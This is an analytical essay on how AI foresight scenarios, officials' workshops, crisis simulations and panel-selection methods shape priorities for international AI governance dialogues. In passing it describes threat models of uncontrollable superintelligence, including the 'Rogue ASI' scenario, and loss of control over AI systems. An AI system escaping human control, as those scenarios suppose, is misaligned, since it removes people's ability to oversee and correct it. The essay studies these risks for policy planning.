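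None of the three organisations gives probabilities for its scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts likelihood outside the scope of its 2026 report, CFG considered adding estimates but decided against it, and Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty is too great. Yet all three publications include opinions about likelihood. The UK report lists universal support for safety standards as an example of a shock that "we don't expect to happen". One of CFG's main takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". The OECD's interviewees mostly expected capabilities in line with Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though they all thought a wide range was possible.

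A chair can't use a scenario set without probabilities to decide which issue is most urgent, but can use it to find issues that arise in every scenario. AI-enabled cyberattacks or other malicious use appear in all five of the UK's 2026 scenarios, including the two in which progress slows, so they are probably worth discussing. Loss of control over AI systems is a serious problem in only two, Open Frontier and Take-Off. That doesn't make it less important, because either scenario could happen, and the number of scenarios containing an issue depends on which scenarios the writers chose.

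### Neutral about policies, but not about issues

The Government Office for Science deliberately leaves UK policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test a policy in futures that don't already assume it or something like it. This makes the scenarios fairly neutral between policy options, but they are not a neutral basis for an agenda, because the choice of uncertainties determines which issues get attention.

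Jobs are the clearest example. CFG considered large-scale job loss as a parameter but dropped it, arguing that it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The UK team gave it a separate score and a section in every scenario. Both decisions are reasonable as method, but a diplomat who read only the UK's six uncertainties would think employment was one of the main questions about AI, even though it is not among CFG's nine parameters.

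The gaps matter for the UN Dialogue, whose seven themes include capacity gaps and human rights, neither of which has its own axis in the UK set. The Office acknowledges that it chose a "deliberately techno-political framing" and that its uncertainties don't explicitly focus on societal impacts, which it encourages users to develop themselves. Users can also change the issues considerably, as the UK's health department did when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and used only the three scenarios that fitted. It also reinterpreted global cooperation as the question of whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. That question is sensible for a health department, but it is more about national advantage than cooperation.

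Policy is also harder to leave out of an international scenario than a domestic one. In Augmented Growth, which is meant to leave out policy, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have set shared safety standards. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the scenario seems to include a British decision to take part in them. A writer who removed every such decision could describe little cooperation involving the UK.

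The omission had another effect in 2023. Most of the experts consulted thought that good outcomes would need government action, so the Government Office for Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario. It also included none with a cooperation score above 3. It then concluded that stronger international collaboration was a low-regret step, reasoning that problems are harder to manage when responses are not global. This may well be true, but the set contained no highly cooperative future to compare the others with.

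The same selection affects how to read the public engagement on the 2023 scenarios. The Office commissioned the research company Thinks to find out how the public saw the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario. Participants agreed that safety mattered more than other factors, such as how capable AI becomes. They thought government and regulators were responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs, and expected organisations that use AI to follow the rules and behave ethically. They found risks easy to imagine, but opportunities harder to grasp and value.

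Participants reacted to five deliberately difficult futures, so it is not surprising that the risks seemed more vivid. The Office also says the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. The results support putting safety and jobs on an agenda, but they are weak evidence that the public cares less about the benefits of AI. A test that included a scenario like Augmented Growth would be more informative.

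### How fast the scenarios age

The UK's first scenario set was already more than a year old when it was published. Parts of it were soon out of date, as the Government Office for Science had warned they might be. In one scenario, AI Disappoints, capabilities improved more slowly than many people expected and investors looked elsewhere. But the Office reported in 2026 that the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. It now thinks that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

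CFG's Plateau scenario is easy to check because it has dates. In it, a shortage of good training data and a lack of investment bring AI progress close to a halt by late 2026. The scenario was roughly right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by then, but the slowdown has not happened. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes new approaches that overcome apparent limits to scaling. Plateau was never a forecast, and CFG's faster scenarios have been more accurate. Still, a workshop that used Plateau unchanged today would ask officials to prepare for a slowdown that they know has not happened.

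In the scenario, the largest public models are also trained on well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶. This matters for agendas because in one ending of Plateau, governments ban the open release of models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. A delegation that used this threshold would fail to cover models as capable as some of the best of 2026.

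The OECD's figures for software tasks aged fastest. They rely on a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. CFG cited the same trend in 2025. According to the OECD, GPT-5 could already handle tasks of 217 minutes, close to the four hours that Progress Stalls allows for 2030. The UK's 2026 report puts the figure at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If that pace held, AI would reach the 48 hours of Progress Slows in early 2027 and the 576 hours of Progress Continues in spring 2028, about two years ahead of the OECD's date.

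These comparisons are approximate. METR (2026) cautioned in January that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Software is one of AI's strongest areas, so these figures can't show whether robots or social skills are ahead of schedule. Even so, the lowest OECD trajectory is no longer possible for software unless AI gets worse, though progress could still stop at a much higher level than that trajectory describes.

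Even the UK's June 2026 set is already partly out of date. At its lowest capability level for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on its own and produces few novel insights. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. In mathematics, at least, AI exceeded the set's lowest level for 2030 within five months of publication. The Office's evidence on speed was already inconsistent when published. An annex gives the seven-month doubling time, but the introduction reports growth from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months.

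The uncertainties have lasted much longer than the capability levels. The UK team rewrote all its evidence and every scenario after 2023 but kept the original questions about access, safety, use and cooperation with only small changes. Organisers preparing for the UN Dialogue in May 2027 could keep an existing set's axes and update its description of AI shortly before the meeting. They should also remove questions that events have answered. For example, CFG's initial list included the result of the 2024 US presidential election and whether more than a billion people would use AI weekly. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026.

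## Workshops and crisis exercises with officials

In a workshop or crisis exercise, organisers bring officials and experts together to react to a possible future, and record the issues they raise. Readers of a scenario set, by contrast, have to work out its implications themselves. The list of issues is attractive to anyone planning a dialogue because it comes from the kind of people who attend dialogues. But the organisers also decide what the participants react to. If they write a crisis in which criminals exploit a freely downloadable AI model, the officials will discuss downloadable models, and the organisers can report that officials see them as a major issue.

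Organisers can shape the findings by choosing the scenario beforehand or by choosing what to write up afterwards. Five exercises since 2020 differ a good deal in how much the organisers shaped the findings, and at which stage.

### An open workshop in Paris

Körber-Stiftung, a German foundation, held a two-day online workshop on AI governance during the 2021 Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. The School of International Futures (SOIF), a foresight organisation, supplied the facilitators. More than 50 people from different regions and professions took part in three consecutive sessions, according to Körber-Stiftung's *The Future of AI*. They discussed healthcare, critical infrastructure, border management, elections and autonomous weapons, as well as concerns common to all of these areas, such as bias, privacy and the divide between the global North and South.

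One of the techniques was the futures wheel, in which participants write a change in the middle of a page, put its direct consequences in a ring around it, put the consequences of those in a second ring, and so on. Suppose the change is that ten countries' border agencies buy the same AI system to assess visa applications. The first ring might contain faster decisions, lower costs and identical errors in all ten countries. In the second ring, the identical errors might lead all ten countries to refuse the same applicants for the same mistaken reason. The third ring might then contain demands for a way to appeal across borders, which an international meeting could discuss. The technique is quick and needs no data, but it doesn't show which consequences are likely, and each ring depends on the guesses in the ring before it.

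The participants also worked with artefacts from the future, which are invented objects from a possible future. SOIF's *Artefacts from the future* describes how the participants picked priority issues and themes, which went into briefs for two designers, Dominique Vassie and Laura Dudek. The designers made the objects overnight, and the participants then used them to look for policy options. One of the four objects is a handwritten poster for a "Data Potluck", which invites people to contribute their data for the good of the community. A poster like this can prompt practical questions that the phrase "data sharing" does not, such as who looks after the data and whether people can take theirs back.

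After the workshop, Körber-Stiftung and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society named four issues for decision-makers:

- cooperation between governments and other stakeholders
- transparency, accountability and trust
- cooperative data governance
- regulations and standards

The organisers' recommendation to support data cooperatives has a visible link to the workshop, since the Data Potluck is a small data cooperative. The material on regulations and standards looks more like the organisers' own work. It is mostly about government procurement and cites Canadian rules and guidance from the World Economic Forum and the EU. Participants may well have raised procurement, but somebody added that detail later.

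The organisers' recommendations don't mention elections or autonomous weapons, although both were among the workshop's policy areas. According to SOIF, participants stressed the need for approaches "beyond Western-based values and worldviews". Körber-Stiftung's closest recommendation, to include historically marginalised communities respectfully, is narrower, because a government can consult such communities and still start from Western values. The organisers also advise against creating new forums "like the World Truth Council". They don't explain the name, which probably came from one of the futures that participants imagined.

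Körber-Stiftung writes that the organisers identified the four issues based on the discussions and the ideas that came out of them. It does not claim that participants ranked or approved the issues, so they are evidence of what two institutions took away from the workshop. A dialogue organiser who wanted to know what the 50 participants considered most important would need the design briefs, which the participants' priorities shaped more directly.

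### Prepared futures in Ottawa

Participants at a workshop in Ottawa had much more material to react to. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held the one-day event on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended under the Chatham House Rule, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. All had received a background paper on AI and national security.

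*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, built the futures from three variables. AI capabilities could follow five paths, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. The most advanced systems could be under human control or not. There could be many leading developers, two or one. Together, these variables give 30 combinations.

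The UK and CFG teams removed inconsistent combinations before using their judgement. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped that step and used their judgement to favour extreme futures, because these are more challenging and usually more neglected. They left out futures in which AI stays at roughly human level, arguing that anyone with such a system could run many fast copies and reach superintelligence almost immediately. That forecast is debatable, and relying on it excludes a period in which governments might have had time to negotiate. Although they consider control highly unlikely if superintelligence arrives soon, they kept two futures with controllable superintelligence because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

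The table separates the main dangers in the authors' descriptions from some of the points that participants added.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger in the authors' description | Added in discussion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: little progress, better control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Foreign interference through private AI companies |
| Precarious Precipice: AI just short of human level overall | Adopting AI too slowly, or so widely that people lose their influence | Permanent loss of human expertise |
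| Hypercompetition: several controllable superintelligences | War between the powers that control them | Leading countries annexing territory |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | A rival's pre-emptive nuclear strike |
| Rogue ASI: uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction or loss of power | Mass starvation caused by attempts to stop the AI |

The main text may include some of the participants' ideas, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted its descriptions from the background paper and updated them later. For example, storing knowledge in durable archives appears in both the main text and the record of the discussion.

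The main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. This is close to the rule used to choose the scenarios. Participants who spent most of a day on superintelligence were unlikely to conclude that governments could ignore it. The report fairly calls its findings preliminary and describes itself as "a starting point to stimulate further reflection". Participants could also comment on a draft. But neither the caveats nor the review shows whether participants would have given superintelligence the same priority if they had set the subject themselves.

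The recommendations on international cooperation also need care, because monitoring and incident reporting are more likely to be the participants' shared priorities than arms-control agreements or a ban on human-level AI. In their executive summary, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing human-level AI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. They also call for arms-control agreements between leading AI powers, and suggest that other governments lay the foundations if those powers won't cooperate yet. They list both the ban and the agreements among recommendations that participants raised. But the closing session produced more modest priorities, including international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed measures and triggers for action, and incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers. The nearest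 thing to a ban came from the Rogue ASI discussion, in which participants wanted international agreements to prevent that scenario altogether.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also divide possible policies into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in particular ones. Shared incident monitoring and emergency protocols are "no regrets" actions, while an enforceable moratorium on superintelligence is a "necessary bet". They argue for starting both as soon as possible because AI might advance suddenly and the stakes are so high, although planners would normally carry out the "no regrets" actions first and only prepare the bets. The division is still useful for a dialogue with limited time, since delegations that disagree about superintelligence could agree to discuss incident monitoring.

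The choice of participants also affected the results. Participants discussed two versions of the Hyperpower scenario, one in which the United States controlled the only superintelligence and one in which China did. In the American version, they saw serious dangers, including nuclear war, but also debated whether the system could solve major world problems. In the Chinese version, they identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some explained the difference by saying the United States was Canada's ally. Chinese officials would presumably have seen the two versions differently, so an organiser could not treat this part of the findings as a neutral list of issues for a meeting that includes China.

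It is also hard to tell how widely participants held these views, because the summary of the discussion mostly attributes them to "some", "several" or "multiple" people.

### RAND's cabinet in crisis

In RAND's "Day After" method, participants act as senior decision-makers who must respond to a crisis that has already begun. The organisers then ask what governments should have prepared. In RAND's American exercises on AGI, participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of top officials, and recommend a response to a development in advanced AI. RAND often repeats a scenario with new participants. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

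RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the method for exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and published their findings in July 2026. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials, who played members of their country's cabinet. In the first of two turns, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Ministers could pressure the company, but only by admitting that their oversight had failed and by acting against a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks independently, so they depended on what the developer told them.

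In the second turn, a competitor appeared with the same capabilities but with open weights and few safety constraints. Ministers lost the leverage they had in the first turn, because stopping the developer would not recall copies already downloaded. The two turns therefore allow a rough comparison between a crisis in which the government can influence the company and one in which it cannot.

RAND counts six dominant issues, but its summary lists seven. The table matches each issue to the part of the scenario most likely to have prompted it.

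| Issue | Likely prompt in the scenario |
|---|---|
| When cyberattacks become a national crisis | Large-scale criminal attacks |
| Whether to act against a national AI champion | The state-backed developer |
| How to manage risks that nobody can measure reliably | The lack of independent evaluation |
| How to prevent misuse of open-weight models | The competitor in the second turn |
| How to protect critical infrastructure | Large-scale criminal attacks |
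| How to use the crisis to build lasting institutions | None in particular |
| Whether to share threat intelligence only with allies | None in particular |

Five of the seven issues follow fairly directly from the script. The script did less to prompt discussion of cooperation with allies, which is also the most useful issue for an international agenda. Officials disagreed over whether to restrict intelligence to a small trusted group or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. A dialogue could address this choice, for example by agreeing on a minimum set of facts that every government would share after an attack.

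The scenario determined what officials discussed more than what they concluded. It could make them discuss whether attacks amounted to a crisis, but it could not ensure that the discussion would use up time needed for the response. When it did, participants wanted thresholds for a crisis agreed in advance. They also wanted reviews of cyberdefences, because agencies didn't know how exposed their systems were and could not decide what to protect first. They found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific advice than to issue broad warnings or say nothing.

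The officials also prioritized independent technical capacity to evaluate AI, multilateral frameworks that governments can activate quickly, and better information from developers. They had found international negotiations too slow during the crisis, but they were all playing ministers in one cabinet, so they saw those negotiations from only one side.

The second turn is a useful test of these priorities. Governments could use public funding and procurement to get information from a company like FlowGPT's developer, but this would do little about a foreign developer that had never received their money. Thresholds, cyberdefence reviews and independent evaluation would help in both turns, so an organiser who is unsure how future AI models will be distributed should probably give these three measures more weight.

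RAND says the exercises are meant to help senior officials engage practically with emerging AI risks. A scripted scenario suits this training aim, because a trainer wants participants to face a particular problem. The script becomes a weakness when somebody uses the results to decide which problems matter most. Running the same crisis in three countries only partly helps. Agreement between the sessions suggests that the issues don't depend on one country's officials, but it doesn't show that they would come up in a different crisis. Germany, the Netherlands and France are also all EU members and military allies, so comparing them is a weak test of whether national differences matter.

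### Forty-three games about an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about competition to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. This section includes the game because it has been played many times and has detailed rules, but most of its players were probably not officials. Companies, think tanks, universities and student groups account for most of the games, and five took place at effective altruism conferences. The paper's list of player groups has no category for governments.

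Players normally form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides how to use its research capacity. It may keep either decision secret. Teams commit to their decisions before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then determines the results.

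The facilitator's decisions depend partly on scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and partly on dice. If China's team secretly tries to steal research from Alphabet, for instance, its chances depend on the two sides' cyber power. Research moves the teams along a "technology tree" of increasingly capable systems and produces "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. The most advanced technology on the tree is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

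Across the games, companies repeatedly raced each other, told governments that safety was important and often neglected it themselves. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common actions. In quite a few games, the side falling behind attacked to stop its rival from deploying transformative AI. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, and participants often broke these agreements. No team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

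Some of these patterns follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. They report that government policy was slow and reactive in most games, but this was the default they had built in, though players could have behaved differently. They also set technical progress faster than they thought most likely, so that players would consider the possibility of faster progress than they expected. An optional rule also encouraged defection somewhat. The facilitator secretly asks each party to a treaty whether it will comply or defect, which at least reminds everyone that cheating is possible.

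The refusal to delay is more informative, because the facilitators explicitly offered the cautious option. But the game has win conditions and a final turn, so a player who waits may lose and will never see the benefits of waiting. A real government expects to exist the following year. The result shows a real danger, but it only covers how people act when they are close to winning a race that is about to end.

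Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unusually frank about these problems. They write that the same people designed the games, ran them and wrote the paper, "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They had filled-in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. To reduce the bias, a fourth author who had not run any of the games led the review, and the facilitators wrote down their answers separately before comparing them. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their answers were not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that other teams build their own games and compare the results.

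The facilitators' changes of mind are perhaps the best evidence that the game produced ideas that were not built into it. All three work in the UK and the United States and are committed to Western values, yet they became more willing to accept China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They had repeatedly seen countries in the game attack out of fear that a rival's AI would end their independence. They now think that a good outcome often requires an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They also admit that nobody knows how to make such a promise binding once one side has the technology. The exercise therefore yielded a specific and difficult topic for a dialogue, namely what the winner of an AI race would owe everyone else.

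The game's structure also favours this topic. Early versions included actors with no advanced AI research and no direct power over it. These players had few options and seldom affected the outcome, so the designers removed them. Leaving them out may be realistic about power, but most countries at the UN Dialogue are in this position. An agenda based on *Intelligence Rising* would give them little to do, and it would miss issues such as access to AI that matter to them for reasons other than power.

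### The Geneva exercise

The exercise in Geneva on 7 July 2026, "Diplomatic Responses to a Regional AI-Enabled Incident", was closer to diplomacy because it dealt with how countries respond to an incident together. Chatham House, a London institute, organised it with AI Safety Asia, a non-profit. They divided the participants into two regional groups and promised to take the findings to later meetings, including the second UN Dialogue.

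A shipping disruption suits this purpose because it affects many countries at once, including those that don't develop AI, and can stay within the Dialogue's civilian mandate. According to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, calls the Dialogue a "dialogue of dialogues" in which governments and others can exchange knowledge. That description leaves some room for findings from outside exercises.

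Both organisers had published their views on AI crises before the exercise. In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued that an AI crisis could lead to credible international governance if decision-makers prepared well. It recommended drafting treaty frameworks that governments could adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and giving AI safety and security institutes a formal role in crises. AI Safety Asia had sought funding on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, for work at the India summit that February, writing that mechanisms for coordination between governments were "limited or absent". In an ACN Newswire press release about its summit sessions, it warned that the next AI crisis would move "at machine speed", faster than diplomacy.

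If the main finding from Geneva is that governments coordinate poorly and should prepare agreements in advance, it will match what the organisers already believed. They may well be right, and RAND's officials reached a similar conclusion about slow negotiations. But participants in a dialogue would learn more from a finding that contradicted the organisers' view. Diplomats might report, for example, that existing maritime channels worked well enough, or that they would not trust another country's AI institute to identify the cause of the incident.

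Having two regional groups could also help separate the scenario's influence from the participants'. If both groups handled the same incident but one called its neighbours first and the other called the AI company first, the difference would have to come from the people, their regions' institutions or the facilitators. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the shared scenario could have produced it. Differences may also be more useful for a dialogue, since they show what the regions would have to negotiate.

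### What each format tends to find

The open workshop in Paris and RAND's crisis exercises produced very different issues. Participants in Paris listed conditions for governing AI over many years, such as who takes part in decisions, how systems explain their results and who controls data. Officials in RAND's exercises found gaps in what a government could do within days, including missing thresholds, unreliable information and slow international talks. Both kinds of issue came up in Ottawa, where participants discussed prepared futures but did not have to manage a crisis. They worried about people's emotional relationships with AI systems and the loss of human skills, and called for early warning and emergency plans.

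The formats explain much of this. Someone who has to advise a cabinet during an attack soon notices that nobody has defined a crisis, but has little reason to mention a gradual loss of skills or the benefits of AI in healthcare. People drawing a futures wheel have time to consider slow changes, but they don't have to act on their ideas, so they may never discover that two governments with the same principles would make opposite decisions. Open workshops are therefore more useful for planning a session on long-term standards, and crisis exercises for planning one on incident response.

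Other differences between the exercises make the comparison less certain. The Paris workshop took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when concerns about advanced AI drew less attention. Security and intelligence officials attended the Ottawa workshop, while the Paris participants came from many fields. If the Paris participants had done a crisis exercise in 2021, they might have focused more on privacy and less on national emergencies.

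A few issues recurred despite these differences. RAND's officials wanted independent capacity to evaluate AI, and Ottawa's participants wanted open international monitoring of capabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that governments need their own technically informed views, independent of lobbying by powerful companies. RAND's and Ottawa's participants both wanted agreed triggers for action. These shared concerns are stronger candidates for an agenda than an issue that appeared in only one scenario, because no single author wrote all the scenarios behind them.

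However, the exercises are not fully independent of one another. Stephen Clare, one of the RAND report's four authors, wrote a 2024 paper with Cass-Beggs proposing an international framework convention on AI. RAND and its partners based their exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which also drew on the OECD's scenarios. Because of these links, the same issues could appear in several exercises even if the participants contributed little.

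Organisers could test this by changing one important fact and running the exercise again. In RAND's crisis, for example, the AI developer could be a foreign company with no state funding. The case for discussing independent evaluation and agreed thresholds internationally would be much stronger if officials still ranked them near the top. A complete change in their priorities would show that the original list depended heavily on FlowGPT.

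## How participants are chosen

Repeating an exercise with different people would be as informative as changing its script, since another group might respond differently to the same crisis or score the same issues differently. Few organisers do either, so readers have to judge a list of priorities partly by who the participants were and who chose them.

### How composition can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, 30 experts rate the importance of two issues from 0 to 10. Twenty-four of the experts work on AI safety in wealthy countries, and six work in countries with few advanced chips.

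| | Loss of control over AI | Access to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the 24 | 8 | 5 |
| Score from each of the 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Average of all 30 experts | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Average with the two groups weighted equally | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The order reverses even though nobody has changed a score. With these numbers, loss of control ranks first only if the first group makes up more than four-sevenths of the panel, or about 57%. Loss of control would therefore rank first if an organiser invited 18 experts from the first group and 12 from the second, but computing power would rank first if the split were 17 and 13.

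Giving the groups equal weight isn't neutral either, because each of the six experts then counts four times as much as each of the 24. If one of the six had given computing power a 1 instead of a 9, its weighted average would fall to 6.3 and loss of control would lead again. It is usually better to publish each group's scores separately, so that a chair can see which groups disagree. The UN did this by region and gender in its 2024 expert survey.

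### Government nomination

In government nomination, each government decides whom to send. For the UN Global Dialogue, the United Nations asked every member state to name its delegation in a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note. For an earlier expert group on AI, the OECD published a list of members with each one's delegation or group. Australia's entries include an industry department official posted to its embassy in Brussels.

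Participants chosen this way can take a finding straight back to their ministries, which makes it more likely to be used. The method tends to miss opposition parties, critics of the government and ministries that don't lead on AI. A government with few specialists may also send whoever is posted nearby.

Rank can narrow the choice further. When the United Nations sought co-chairs for the Dialogue's thematic discussions, it asked states to nominate a head of state or government, a minister or another high-level representative, and required other organisations to nominate someone senior. A minister attracts attention to a session, but an official who handles AI incidents every week may know better which topics it should cover.

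### Invitation and referral

In most small exercises, the organiser invites people it knows and may ask them to suggest others. This is quick and brings in expertise, but it misses people outside the organiser's network. Referrals alone don't help much, because experts tend to recommend their colleagues. The UN's 2024 survey partly corrected for this with targeted referrals.

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures is the easiest panel to examine. According to the OECD's *Summary Expert Forum on Generative AI and AI Foresight* (2023), the secretariat's AI team and the three co-chairs assembled the group in close collaboration with the working party of national officials. The OECD attached a list of 54 participants to its summary of the July 2023 meeting and listed 37 for September. Five people on each list worked for or advised the OECD. The tables count the others, first by where their employer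 is based and then by sector. Some cases are borderline, such as think tanks at universities.

| Employer's base | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 13 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Rest of Europe | 11 | 8 |
| Canada | 1 | 3 |
| Japan | 3 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| None (independent) | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **49** | **32** |

| Sector | July 2023 | September 2023 |
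|---|---|---|
| Government | 6 | 5 |
| Business | 9 | 5 |
| Academia | 17 | 9 |
| Non-profits, think tanks and associations | 16 | 13 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **49** | **32** |

American and British employers account for 63% of the July list and 59% of the September list. Neither list includes an employer based in Africa, Latin America, China or India. The OECD reports that the group came from at least 21 countries, presumably counting nationalities, since the employers are based in far fewer. About a third of the members were women, and the OECD promised to increase that share.

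The September list is probably the better record of attendance. The July list has exactly as many names as the group had members, but the OECD says some members could not join that meeting, so the July list may show the group's members rather than the people who attended.

The group discussed its early survey results at its September meeting. OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are on the July list but not the September one, which includes only two large technology companies, IBM and Intel. The OECD held the September meeting twice, two days apart, to suit different time zones, but nobody based in Japan is on the list. Absent members could still fill in the survey, so their absence affects the discussion of the scores more than the scores themselves.

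The OECD published summaries of the group's meetings in June 2024, November 2024 and March 2025. The summaries link to the group's membership page but don't include attendance lists. Government delegates and other experts could also attend the first two meetings, so the membership page doesn't show who took part.

### Quotas for stakeholder groups

Some organisers begin by mapping stakeholders. They list the groups that a policy affects or that can influence it, decide how many seats each should have, and recruit people to fill them. This can bring in people the organisers would not otherwise have thought to invite, but any group they leave off the map gets no seats. The method also hides differences within a group, because either a bank or a chip start-up can fill a seat for business.

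*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) cites research showing that expert foresight is prone to bias, and argues that laypeople can fill experts' blind spots. The recruitment target was 52 people in the EU from each of three groups: news consumers, technology developers and content creators. The final sample was 119. Each participant wrote a story of about 300 words on generative AI and the news five years ahead, and the three groups brought different perspectives.

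However, choosing participants more broadly removes only part of the bias. Kieslich and colleagues asked everyone for a story about risks or negative impacts, which limited the range of answers. They also wrote the questionnaire in English, which excluded many Europeans.

A German government project on the future of internet governance shows another way to widen a panel. Julia Pohle, who led the drafting, described the process in the Internet Governance Forum session *Open Forum #78 Shaping the Future with Multistakeholder Foresight* (2025). The digital ministry invited a task force from universities, business, civil society and the technical community, which collected the factors that might shape the next 15 years and wrote four scenarios. Because all the members were from Germany, Pohle interviewed specialists from other parts of the world to test the scenarios and add ideas. A workshop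 with additional participants followed.

Two of the interviewees spoke at the same session, and both had enjoyed the interviews. One liked thinking aloud with no target outcome, unlike in interviews where a researcher wants support for a thesis. But one of them would have preferred to join a group, and found the division into civil society, business, government and technical community one-dimensional.

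That preference suggests the main weakness of interviews, which is that an interviewee can supply an idea but cannot argue with the task force about which four futures to keep. The task force also found that states, especially the United States and China, drove events in nearly all of its scenarios, so it is odd that nobody from either country helped to choose them. Organisers who can't afford an international task force could at least invite a few outsiders to the meeting where they select the scenarios.

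### Open application

With an open call, anyone who meets the conditions can apply, and the organiser chooses among the applicants. This reaches people the organiser has never heard of, but it misses those who don't see the call or can't afford unpaid work, and the conditions can exclude many others. In September 2026, for example, *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026) invited people already shaping concrete policy proposals on AI and human rights to apply to working groups on global AI policy. That condition is sensible for a working group, but it would exclude a nurse whose hospital has just bought an AI system.

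Letting anyone take part does not guarantee a broader response. When the OECD surveyed its expert network on risk thresholds in 2024, it also ran a public consultation, which drew 45 participants compared with 166 for the survey (OECD, 2025).

The UN's consultation before the Global Dialogue reached further. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs had also held online and in-person consultations, which probably widened participation. Because a government and a small charity each count as one submission, these shares don't show how many people supported the suggestions.

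### Choosing citizens by lottery

A stratified lottery selects ordinary people at random while keeping the panel similar to the population. The numbers below are invented.

1. The organiser defines the population, such as the adults of one country, and the size of the panel, here 40.
2. It posts invitations to 10,000 randomly drawn addresses.
3. Some recipients volunteer, here 300, and give their age, gender, region and education.
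4. The organiser sets quotas from the census. If 30% of adults have a degree, graduates get 12 seats and everyone else gets 28.
5. A computer draws 40 volunteers at random, subject to all the quotas.
6. The organiser pays the panel, covers travel and childcare, and sends everyone the same briefing.

If half of the 300 volunteers are graduates, each graduate has a 12 in 150 chance of selection, or 8%, and each non-graduate has a 28 in 150 chance, or about 19%. The quotas correct for graduates' greater willingness to volunteer, but not for anything the organiser did not measure. If people who are worried about AI are more likely to reply, the panel will be more worried than the public, however well it matches the census.

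The organiser chooses the population, the quotas and the question, but not which volunteers get seats, so it is hard to pack the panel with people who favour a particular outcome. The method still misses people without a fixed address and the 97% who didn't volunteer.

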